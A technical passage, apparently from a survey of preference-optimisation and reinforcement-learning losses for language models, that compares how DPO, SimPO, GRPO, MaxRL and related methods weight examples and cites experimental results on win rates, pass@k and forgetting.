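| IPO | m | 1 − 2m | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| SLiC, δ = 1 | log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) | 1 below δ, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SimPO | s | σ(−s), divided by length | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| KTO | u, for a single answer | σ(u)σ(−u) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

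The curves differ most on examples the policy gets badly wrong. IPO gives these examples the most weight, DPO gives them nearly its maximum, and KTO gives them little. Which is better depends on whether the labels are correct, since these examples are the most useful when labeled correctly and the most harmful when mislabeled.

The choice of margin matters as well as the curve. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 3 higher than the preferred one. If training narrows the gap to 1, then m = 2 and DPO's weight has fallen to 0.12, although the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the reference model favored the rejected answer in about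 45% of pairs even after it had been aligned with SimPO.

Their fix, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs, which raises the weight in the example from 0.12 to 0.73. They trained one Llama-3-8B checkpoint with DPO and with HyPO, using the same data and settings. HyPO's answers won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO's. The policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs with HyPO, up from 55.9% with DPO. The two runs differ only in their weights, so this is good evidence that the weights matter, though the effect is moderate. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 41% over DPO, also reflects a stronger reference model and an added margin. Without those two additions, HyPO keeps about half of its gain on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with GPT-4 as judge.

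### Comparing the losses on the same pairs

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts many of these losses into one framework. Training reduces the distance between the reward gap implied by the policy's log-ratios, m, and the gap given by an explicit reward model, the target gap. With a logistic distance, the weight on the preferred answer is proportional to σ(target gap) − σ(m). DPO is the special case in which the target gap is infinite, so σ(target gap) is 1. With a squared distance, fresh samples and a suitable baseline, the update matches that of RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the other answers' average reward as its baseline.

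Their experiment removes a common source of confusion. Most comparisons train on one set of human preferences and test on an unrelated benchmark. Sun and colleagues instead let a single large reward model stand in for the human judge throughout. They started from Llama 3 models after SFT, sampled several answers to each of 120,000 prompts, and paired the highest-scoring answer with a random other one. They then measured how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. All the methods in this table used two answers per prompt from the fixed dataset:

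| Loss | Win rate, 8B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Logistic, graded target | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Squared, graded target | 63.3% | 72.1% |

The three losses with a logistic curve finished within three points of each other at both sizes. It made little difference whether they used a reference model, or whether the weight took account of how much better the preferred answer was. KTO and the squared loss did clearly worse. So the shape of the curve matters, but reasonable losses with the same shape perform similarly once tuned. The 70B figures come from single runs, and the test measures how highly this one judge rates the answers.

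Sun and colleagues also kept two of the weighting rules fixed and replaced the stored answers with fresh ones from the current policy, four per prompt. This raised the logistic rule's score from 70.2% to 78.6% at 8B and from 77.1% to 85.7% at 70B, a larger gain than any switch among the logistic losses. The gain depended on the true judge scoring the new answers. When a reward model learned from the preference pairs scored them instead, the same online method reached only 57.3% and 52.9%, well below ordinary DPO.

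They did not test IPO or SLiC, but Yuan and colleagues include SLiC in their results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Starting from a Llama-3-8B base model after SFT, SLiC scored 14.3%, KTO 18.4%, DPO 23.0% and SimPO 30.1%. Starting from Meta's own instruction-tuned version, the scores were 25.1%, 30.5%, 31.5% and 32.1%. The losses rank in the same order, but the gap between SLiC and SimPO is less than half as large, so the choice of loss mattered less for a model that had already been through alignment.

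### Adding explicit weights to pairs

DPO's weight depends only on the policy and the reference model. A pair in which one answer is slightly better and a pair in which one answer is a disaster start with the same weight. Some recent methods multiply the loss by a further factor to correct this. (WPO, for example, weights pairs by how likely the current policy is to write them.)

*Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights each pair of answers by two factors. The quality factor is σ(η(S⁺ − S⁻)), where S⁺ and S⁻ are scores from an outside judge and η sets the scale. The performance factor is [1 − σ(d)]^γ, where d is the policy's length-normalised margin minus a fixed threshold and γ is set to 3. *Uni-DPO* uses both because the judge's score gap and the policy's margin are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.07 across the training pairs.

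The performance factor affects the weights much more than the quality factor does. If the judge agrees with the label, the quality factor lies between 0.5 and 1, so it can't make one pair count more than twice as much as another. The performance factor falls from 0.68 at d = −2 to 0.0017 at d = 2, a ratio of about 400. DPO's own weight changes by a factor of seven over the same range.

On AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, a Llama-3-8B base model scored 15.5% with DPO, 19.4% with SimPO and 23.8% with Uni-DPO. On eight mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.6, 53.7 and 56.8 with the same three methods, in that order. Removing Uni-DPO's quality factor lowered the Llama base model's AlpacaEval score from 23.8% to 19.7%, and removing the performance factor lowered it to 22.1%. Removing length normalisation, which is also a weight because it divides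 by length, had the largest effect. It lowered the score to 5.2%, below the 5.7% of the model before preference training, but made almost no difference for the instruction-tuned Llama.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the factor from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs, so the method, MADPO, uses no new human judgements. If the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by h, the factor is

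σ(c·h) / σ(h)

where c is above 1 when the two answers are close in reward and below 1 when they are far apart. If the rejected answer is far ahead according to the reward model, the factor is simply 1, because the formula would otherwise explode.

For a pair with h = 1 and c = 4, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose the better answer. Labels that agree with the reward model get a factor of 1.34 and labels that disagree get 0.07, so the policy trains as if the split were 98 to 2. Rho calls this amplifying close pairs, but its effect is largely to discard labels that disagree with the reward model. For obvious pairs with the expected label, the factor never falls below a half.

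Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and reported net win rates (wins minus losses), with a language model as judge. MADPO beat DPO by 31 to 35 points, IPO by 65 to 68 and β-DPO by 2 to 11, depending on the sampling temperature. Against the untrained model, DPO's net win rate was 42–45%. Amplification alone raised that to 80–83%, and damping alone to 48–52%. These effects are large for a change of weights on a fixed set of pairs, and they are the strongest support for the weight view among these experiments. However, they come from one task and one model, and the data was deliberately mixed to include both clear and doubtful preferences, which is where reweighting helps most.

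### Why both answers can become less likely

With equal and opposite weights, one would expect the preferred answer to become more likely and the rejected one less likely. Often both become less likely. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step of size ηw, where η is the learning rate and w is the weight, the changes are

log π(y⁺|x): ηw (g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻)
log π(y⁻|x): ηw (g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻)

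The gap between the two answers' log-probabilities grows by ηw|g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative, so the loss falls as intended. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever g⁺·g⁻ is greater than g⁺·g⁺. This can happen when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that making the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred one less likely, and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this *gradient entanglement*.

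The preferred answer can lose probability only if the answers share parameters. If every answer had its own adjustable score, the step would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's. Suppose a model can answer "Never", "No" or "Yes", with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and has a single adjustable parameter. Each unit increase in the parameter raises the three scores by 0, 1 and 3. Training on "No" over "Never" increases the parameter, because that widens the gap between their scores. After an increase of 0.5, "Never" has fallen to 0.08 and "No" to 0.25, while "Yes" has risen to 0.68. "No" is now more than three times as likely as "Never", up from twice as likely, but the model usually answers "Yes", the opposite of both.

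The words in this example come from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which reports that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply increases the probability of "Yes". The paper calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement", and describes it as "catastrophic" when the probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning. It traces the effect to the geometry of the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, and finds it even in one-word cases like this. Earlier work had attributed the effect to complications in the training pipeline.

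We can't predict from the weights alone where the lost probability will go, because every pair with the same margin has the same weights. Displacement is not always harmful, since the probability may go to better answers that the dataset doesn't contain.

One remedy is to make the weights unequal. Peng and colleagues add an SFT term on the preferred answer. The term applies only when the answer has a high quality score and the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Removing the term lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points for the base model and 1.0 for the instruction-tuned one.

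Another is to choose rejected answers that resemble the preferred ones less. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with DPO on code and mathematics, varying only the source of the rejected answers. At every size, wrong answers from smaller models worked better than the model's own mistakes. The 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on code problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the rejected answers came from a one-billion-parameter Llama instead of a model of its own size. They attribute this to near misses sharing too much with the correct answer. If the task calls for max(xs), the wrong answer max(0, max(xs)) also picks out the maximum, so training against it works partly against the right solution, whereas min(xs) gives a clean contrast. The loss and the starting weights were the same in every run, so the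 gain came from what the rejected answers contained.

### A good margin with no change in behaviour

DPO can also raise the preferred answer's probability without changing the model's behaviour. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three failed attempts to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one, they paired good refusals with the model's own compliant answers to harmful requests and ran DPO with β = 0.1. By the end of training, the average margin was 1.03 and the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

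The preferred answers had become more likely, so this was not likelihood displacement. Their average reward, β times the log-ratio, had risen to 0.85, which means that a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely as under the reference model. But if a refusal starts at one in a billion, that increase only brings it to about one in 200,000. DPO's margin measures changes relative to the reference model, not the probabilities that determine which answers are sampled.

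Menezes and colleagues overstate the margin by calling it perfect. A pair at m = 1.03 still has a weight factor of 0.26, about half its starting value, so training was unfinished by DPO's own measure, and a longer run might have changed the behaviour. The test was also small, and the run dates from the model's first generation, but it does show that ranking every pair correctly is a poor sign of success.

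SFT on 1,539 refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers worked. The second-generation model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, up from between about 1% and 3%. Both the data and the model changed, so this isn't a controlled comparison with DPO. But SFT gives a refusal a weight of 1 no matter how much more likely it has become than under the reference model, so training keeps raising its probability until it is likely in absolute terms.

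## What each weighting makes the model maximise

When a program marks each answer right or wrong, we can work out exactly what a set of weights makes training maximise on average. Davis and Recht proved that many methods maximise the average of h(p) over prompts. Here p is the pass rate (the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly), and h is an increasing function determined by the weights.

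### From weights to an objective

In their setting, each training step draws M answers to one prompt from the current policy, marks each answer correct or wrong, and updates the policy using a weight for each answer. That weight may depend only on whether the answer is correct and on s, the number of correct answers among the other M − 1. A correct answer has weight bₛ and a wrong one has weight aₛ.

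To prove the theorem, hold the other answers fixed and average over the remaining one. Because π ∇log π = ∇π, the correct answers together contribute bₛ∇p. The wrong answers have total probability 1 − p, so they contribute −aₛ∇p. The average update is therefore (bₛ − aₛ)∇p. Averaging over s as well gives h′(p)∇p, where

h′(p) = Σₛ (bₛ − aₛ) × P(s of the other M − 1 answers are correct)

The probability on the right depends only on p and M, so h′ is a function of the pass rate. By the chain rule, h′(p)∇p is the gradient of h(p). If correct answers always get more weight than wrong ones, h is increasing.

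Adding the same number to both weights has no effect on average, so only the gap between them matters here. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes the gap 1 − 1/M for every s, which only shrinks the step slightly.

Plain REINFORCE has a gap of 1, so h(p) = p and training maximises the average pass rate.

For rejection sampling, Davis and Recht analyse the version that averages the gradient over the correct answers and skips the prompt if there are none. When at least one answer is correct, that average is an unbiased estimate of ∇log p, which equals ∇p/p. The chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^M. Multiplying the two gives

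h′(p) = [1 − (1 − p)^M] / p

As M grows, this approaches 1/p, the slope of log p. Training can target log p exactly by sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers, but at p = 0.01 each correct answer takes 100 attempts on average.

This result depends on dividing by the number of correct answers, so two implementations of rejection sampling can maximise different objectives. If the code keeps every correct answer at weight 1 and divides by a constant, the method is REINFORCE without a baseline, and h(p) = p again. Keeping one randomly chosen correct answer per prompt gives the near-logarithmic h(p).

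GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for right-or-wrong rewards and many samples. Its prompt weight is then 1/√(p(1 − p)), so h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same function independently. Dividing by the variance instead would give roughly the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Davis and Recht also show how to start from a chosen h and find the weights. For any smooth h, setting the gap bₛ − aₛ to h′(s/(M − 1)) makes the objective approach h as M grows.

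### How much each prompt counts

The average update over a dataset is the mean of h′(p)∇p across prompts, so h′(p) is the weight on each prompt. The rows for eight samples follow from the exact formula.

| Method | Prompt weight h′(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, unlimited samples | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 samples | [1 − (1 − p)⁸]/p | 7.7 | 1.99 | 1.11 |
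| GRPO, unlimited samples | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 3.33 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | from the sum over s | 2.6 | 1.86 | 2.33 |

The hardest prompt gets a weight of 100 only in the limit of infinitely many samples. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing, which reduces the weight to 7.7. With M samples per prompt, rejection sampling cannot give a prompt a weight above M, and GRPO's weight on very hard prompts is at most √(M − 1), or 2.65 for eight samples. In practice, the number of samples affects the weight on hard prompts almost as much as the formula does.

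The methods also weight easy prompts differently. As the model's success rate p on a prompt approaches 1, the prompt's weight falls towards 1 under rejection sampling but rises again under GRPO. With unlimited samples, GRPO gives a prompt at p = 0.99 the same weight as one at p = 0.01.

A prompt with a large weight can still improve slowly, because ∇p is tiny when p is near zero. Suppose a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of a correct answer to a prompt. Then ∇p is p(1 − p), and the push on that number is p(1 − p) under REINFORCE, √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and 1 − p under log p. GRPO therefore pushes hardest on prompts that the model gets right half the time. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and points out that on a dataset of mostly hard prompts, the easier ones learn faster. With eight samples, rejection sampling pushes the p = 0.5 prompt 6.5 times as hard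 as the p = 0.01 prompt, GRPO 18 times as hard and REINFORCE 25 times as hard.

One remedy is to draw more answers to hard prompts. *SERA* (2026) does this within a fixed total budget, drawing up to 64 answers per prompt. With 64 answers, the rejection-sampling weight at p = 0.01 rises from 7.7 to 47.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) instead treats the same factor, division by the standard deviation, as an adaptive step size that adjusts how far training moves on each prompt to suit the local curvature of the objective. Both interpretations describe the same update, and which one is more useful depends on whether training gets close to solving every prompt. If it does, the factor mostly affects speed, since a model that can answer every prompt correctly maximises every h at once. If training stops earlier, or if progress on one prompt reduces progress on another, the factor also affects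 which prompts the final model can solve.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p, and say h's practical effect across many prompts is hard to guess. Later experiments suggest the effect can be large.

### The logarithm as a sum of pass@k terms

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for log p. Supervised classifiers maximise the log-probability of the right label, and they see no good reason for reinforcement learning to maximise the plain probability instead. Their argument starts from the series

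log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Its complement, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. So

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term.

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p. Training for pass@8 alone would give a prompt weight of 7.5 at p = 0.01, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and almost nothing at p = 0.9, so it would nearly abandon a prompt once the model could solve it half the time. Dividing each term by k and adding up the first T terms gives a gentler weight:

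1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹ = [1 − (1 − p)ᵀ] / p

This is the rejection-sampling weight with M = T. Drawing more answers to each prompt therefore brings what this method maximises closer to log p, whereas under REINFORCE extra answers only reduce the noise.

Their method, MaxRL, gives each answer the weight (reward − group mean) / group mean, and skips groups with no correct answer. The only difference from GRPO is that it divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation. (Skipping the baseline in failed groups makes T one less than the number of samples.) For groups of eight:

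| Correct answers in the group | MaxRL, correct / wrong | GRPO, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / −1 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.14 / −1 | 0.38 / −2.65 |

In every row, the ratio between the two weights is the same for both methods, so a given group's update has the same direction under both and differs only in size.

### What happened when the weights changed

Tajwar and colleagues trained every method with one step per batch of fresh answers, so the importance ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. Two of their experiments include a range of baselines. In the first, they trained a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In the second, they trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve 17 × 17 mazes. Both experiments sampled 128 answers per prompt. Among the baselines, RLOO is a form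 of REINFORCE, the entropy bonus rewards varied output, and PKPO trains directly for pass@k, here with k = 16.

| Method | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@1024 | Maze pass@1 | Maze pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 27.5 | 48.5 | not in this comparison | not in this comparison |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 48.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 31.1 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| PKPO | 30.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
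| MaxRL | 33.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 94.3 |

On GSM8K, the differences are modest with one attempt and very large with 1,024. RLOO and GRPO peaked sooner, after about ten passes over the data. MaxRL overtook them only at about thirty, so a shorter run would have favoured GRPO.

The objective doesn't fully predict the result, however. PKPO was trained to maximise pass@16, but MaxRL scored higher on it in both tasks (60.3 against 53.6 on GSM8K). RLOO maximises pass@1 but scored lowest on it. After thousands of noisy steps, a method's results on new prompts can be quite different from what it maximises on the training prompts.

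Maximising √p gives a prompt weight of 1/(2√p), which resembles GRPO's weight on hard prompts but doesn't rise again on easy ones. MaxRL beat this objective too, by about 20% at pass@2048 on GSM8K. So GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts can't be the whole reason it does worse than MaxRL, and how strongly a method weights hard prompts seems to matter as well.

In the largest experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 answers to each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. It also raised pass@k above both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition when given 4,096 attempts at each. After GRPO training it still solved 23, gaining one problem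 and losing another. After MaxRL training it solved 27, including every problem that either of the other two solved.

These results strongly support the weight view, because the methods differ by one line of code. But each method trains on its own policy's answers, so changing the weights soon changes the data too. With MaxRL, the model produced at least one correct answer to more of the training prompts, which gave it more to learn from.

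The image-classification test in the MaxRL paper is less informative than it looks, because REINFORCE may have failed largely because its steps were too small. The test trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on ImageNet, where log p can be maximised exactly. With at least 1,024 guesses per image, MaxRL approached the exact method, while REINFORCE never got past a pass rate of 0.003. But an untrained network has a pass rate of about 0.001 on every image. At that stage 1/p is nearly the same for all images, so it acts like a learning rate up to a thousand times higher. The experiments covered learning rates only up to ten times the one used.

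*Don't Let Gains FADE* measures how steeply pass@k improves with k. A flatter curve after training means easy prompts improved more than hard ones. The slope was 0.39 for the base model, 0.34 after GRPO and 0.37 after MaxRL. Multiplying GRPO's weights by the share of wrong answers in the group, which cuts the weight on easy prompts, kept the slope at 0.39.

By contrast, Yang (2026) reports in *ANCORA* that dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation made no large or consistent difference to final performance in early exploratory runs. ANCORA trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model both to write programming problems and to solve them, with a formal verifier as the judge. Yang says that the runs were not a controlled comparison and that the project uses the mean because the mathematics is cleaner. The finding would make sense if most of the problems in those runs had similar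 pass rates. The two rules would then differ by a roughly constant factor, which amounts to a change of learning rate.

There may also be a limit to what any weighting can do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models this kind of training as shifting probability between solution strategies that many prompts share. It proves that once the strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt. On this account, the weights determine which prompts get worse. If the success rate falls on the hardest prompts, the base model overtakes the trained one at large k. This is compatible with the AIME result, since a prompt's success rate can fall a long way before 4,096 attempts all fail.

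### Beyond the logarithm

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the family of prompt weights p^(−γ), in which a larger γ favours hard prompts more strongly. Setting γ = 0 gives REINFORCE, and γ = 1 gives the objective log p. At p = 0.01, the weight is 10 for γ = 0.5 and 1,000 for γ = 1.5. For a finite group of answers, Zheng derives weights that exactly match a truncated version of each objective, as MaxRL's estimator does for γ = 1.

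In this family, a larger γ puts more emphasis on hard prompts but makes the updates noisier. Leaving baselines aside, if one answer in a group of eight is correct, its gradient is multiplied by 1/8 at γ = 0, by 1 at γ = 1 and by 4.5 at γ = 2. If all eight are correct, their average gradient is multiplied by 1 at all three values. So when γ is above 1, a single lucky success moves the model further than eight successes do. Zheng shows that the noise comes from the random number of successes and from differences between correct answers, and that both parts grow with the square of the multiplier.

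To choose γ, Zheng compares steps of equal length, so that a larger step doesn't pass for a better direction. If each prompt has its own parameters, the gain in a chosen test metric is proportional to

Σ v′ w ℓ / √(Σ w² ℓ)

where each sum runs over prompts, w is the prompt weight, v′ is how much the metric gains from a small rise in that prompt's pass rate, and ℓ is how strongly the pass rate responds to the parameters. Zheng concludes that γ = 1 is a useful reference point but not always the best choice, and proposes subtracting a penalty for noise and picking γ afresh as training goes on.

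By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the criterion's ratio is largest when w is proportional to v′. If the metric is pass@1, v′ is 1 for every prompt, so the criterion favours plain REINFORCE. Yet MaxRL beat RLOO on pass@1 by almost six points on GSM8K. The criterion covers only one step and assumes that progress on one prompt never affects another, so the advantage of emphasising hard prompts probably comes from what it leaves out. *RL2ML* contains theory and illustrative curves but no training runs, so we don't know whether its rule for choosing γ works.

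Two sets of weights with the same h can train models of different quality, because one can give noisier gradients than the other. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) started from PKPO's weights and subtracted a baseline that leaves the average update unchanged. This cut the gradient's variance by 77% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.4% for the Llama model and by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

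### Where the proofs stop

The theorem holds only when rewards are either right or wrong. With graded rewards, GRPO no longer follows the gradient of any increasing function of average reward. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three possible answers and groups of two. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the reward difference and keeps only its sign. Suppose three equally likely answers have rewards 1, r and 0, with r between 0 and 1. The middle answer scores above one of the others and below the other, so GRPO's average push on it is zero, whatever the value of r. The gradient of average reward would push it down if r were 0.1 and up if r were 0.9.

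This also happens in larger groups. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups weights of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Replacing the standard deviation with a fixed scale made training improve faster and reach a higher peak, although the replacement also changed the overall step size.

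Learned reward models give noisy scores, so if all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, most of the differences between their scores may be noise. GRPO's normalisation then scales those differences up to the same size as real ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under this normalisation the noise in the update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

The zero point of the scores is also arbitrary, because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between them. Adding a constant to every score leaves GRPO's weights unchanged but changes MaxRL's. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give MaxRL weights of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, while scores of 11, 12 and 13, which represent the same preferences, give −0.08, 0 and 0.08. Tajwar and colleagues extended MaxRL to graded rewards by maximising the logarithm of the average reward, and it beat GRPO on mazes where shorter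 paths earned more. The maze reward has a natural zero and is never negative, unlike the typical reward model's score.

A KL penalty inside the reward causes a similar problem even when the judge's marks are binary, because the penalised rewards can take more than two values. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that if GRPO subtracts the penalty before normalising, its update doesn't match the intended objective whenever the penalty differs between answers in a group. Averaging over each answer's tokens, as GRPO does, also makes the theorem fail, because the weight then depends on length as well as correctness.

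Finally, the proofs assume that every update uses fresh answers from the current policy. PPO and GRPO often break this assumption by taking several steps on one batch, which brings in importance ratios and clipping. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* limits the arcsine result to the on-policy gradient, not the clipped objective. Ordinary rejection sampling departs further from the assumption, because all its answers come from the starting model. Its first step follows the gradient of a function close to log p. After that, a prompt's weight no longer falls as the model gets better at it, and training pulls the policy towards the starting model's mix of correct answers.

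## The view that where the samples come from matters more

The theory so far mostly assumed that each update uses fresh answers from the current policy. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it would write now, while SFT usually trains it on answers from another source. On the second view, this difference explains most of the gap in results, and the weights explain less.

Papers on this subject often mix three outcomes, though a method can do well on one and badly on another. The task score is accuracy on new examples of the trained task. Forgetting is the loss of abilities unrelated to the training, and researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting. Generalisation is success on harder or altered versions of the trained task.

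The argument for the sampling view starts with a case where all the weights are equal. Suppose a model answers a question in two ways, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Both are correct, so both get weight 1. If the training answers come from the model, the gradients cancel on average and nothing changes. If they come from a dataset that contains only B, and each answer has its own adjustable score, the first step raises B's score by 0.8 and lowers A's by 0.8. This makes the model less likely to give its usual answer, even though that answer is correct.

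*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this effect in a one-token linear model. Even when every demonstration is correct, SFT also fits the demonstrations' style, which can shift the boundary the model learned earlier between right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients and a symmetric starting point avoids the problem, because correct answers get the same reward whatever their style.

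### Fresh answers in preference training

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied the age of the answers while keeping the loss fixed. They drew a batch of answers from the policy, split it into groups of 64, and took one training step on each group, so the answers in a larger batch were older by the last step.

In one synthetic task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference model rarely wrote. PPO shortened its answers faster with batches of 64 or 128 than with 192 or 256. In another task, the reward favoured answers of average length, which the reference model often wrote, and batch size made almost no difference. When a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on general instructions, using answers sampled from a more recent version of the model also raised the reward,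 both with REINFORCE and with reward-weighted regression.

Fresh sampling helps most when the reference model rarely writes the best answers. As the policy moves towards those answers, they become more common in its new samples but remain rare in the old ones. Tajwar and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of bad answers had a separate benefit, which added to that of fresh sampling. However, they judged the methods by reward, so these experiments are evidence only about the task score.

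### Separating the source of answers from negative examples

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets when trained with GRPO and with SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers were correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and coding.

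How much a method forgets depends on its training settings, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. With GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with a substantial loss of older abilities, with the largest drop in mathematics.

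GRPO differs from SFT in two obvious ways, because it uses the policy's own answers and it pushes down the wrong ones. On the chemistry task, they tried all four combinations:

| Source of the answers | Pushes down wrong answers | Ignores wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Other models | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce is a form of online rejection sampling because it gives the policy's own correct answers weight 1 and its wrong answers weight 0. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO caused forgetting similar to SFT's. Forgetting therefore depended more on where the answers came from than on negative weights.

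The cleanest comparison in the table is between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT, because both train only on correct answers and give each one weight 1. But they weight prompts differently. Under 1–0 Reinforce, a prompt counts in proportion to its pass rate, so a question the model never gets right has no effect. SFT had a GPT-4o answer to every question, including those. Someone who holds the weight view could attribute some of the forgetting to these hard prompts.

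### Why on-policy training stays close to the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. They found that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting on old tasks.

They tested this most thoroughly with a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many perfect solutions. Reinforcement learning could settle on any of them, while SFT taught an arbitrary one, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained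 only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, the quadratic function of KL explained 71%.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Any mixture of A and B scores 100%. The mixture closest to the original keeps their four-to-one ratio, so A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2. Its KL divergence from the original is log 2, or 0.69. SFT on a teacher that always writes B leads to a divergence of log 10, or 2.30.

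Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with right-or-wrong rewards, policy gradient training converges to the perfect policy closest to the original. The proof assumes that the policy fits its own correct answers fully or almost fully before it draws new ones. Real training takes only one or a few gradient steps on each batch. If each answer has its own score, these steps favour the more likely answer, so A's share rises above 0.8. But a policy that always writes A is still only 0.92 from the original, much closer than one that always writes B. So the theorem doesn't describe real training exactly, but its main conclusion holds in this example.

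SFT can also cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if it has the right data. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the fully accurate labelling closest to the original network's predictions, and SFT on labels drawn from it gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. In another test, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. On this account, training on answers close to those the model would have written anyway protects old abilities, and sampling from the current policy is one way to get such answers.

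### Ruling out the advantage and the KL penalty

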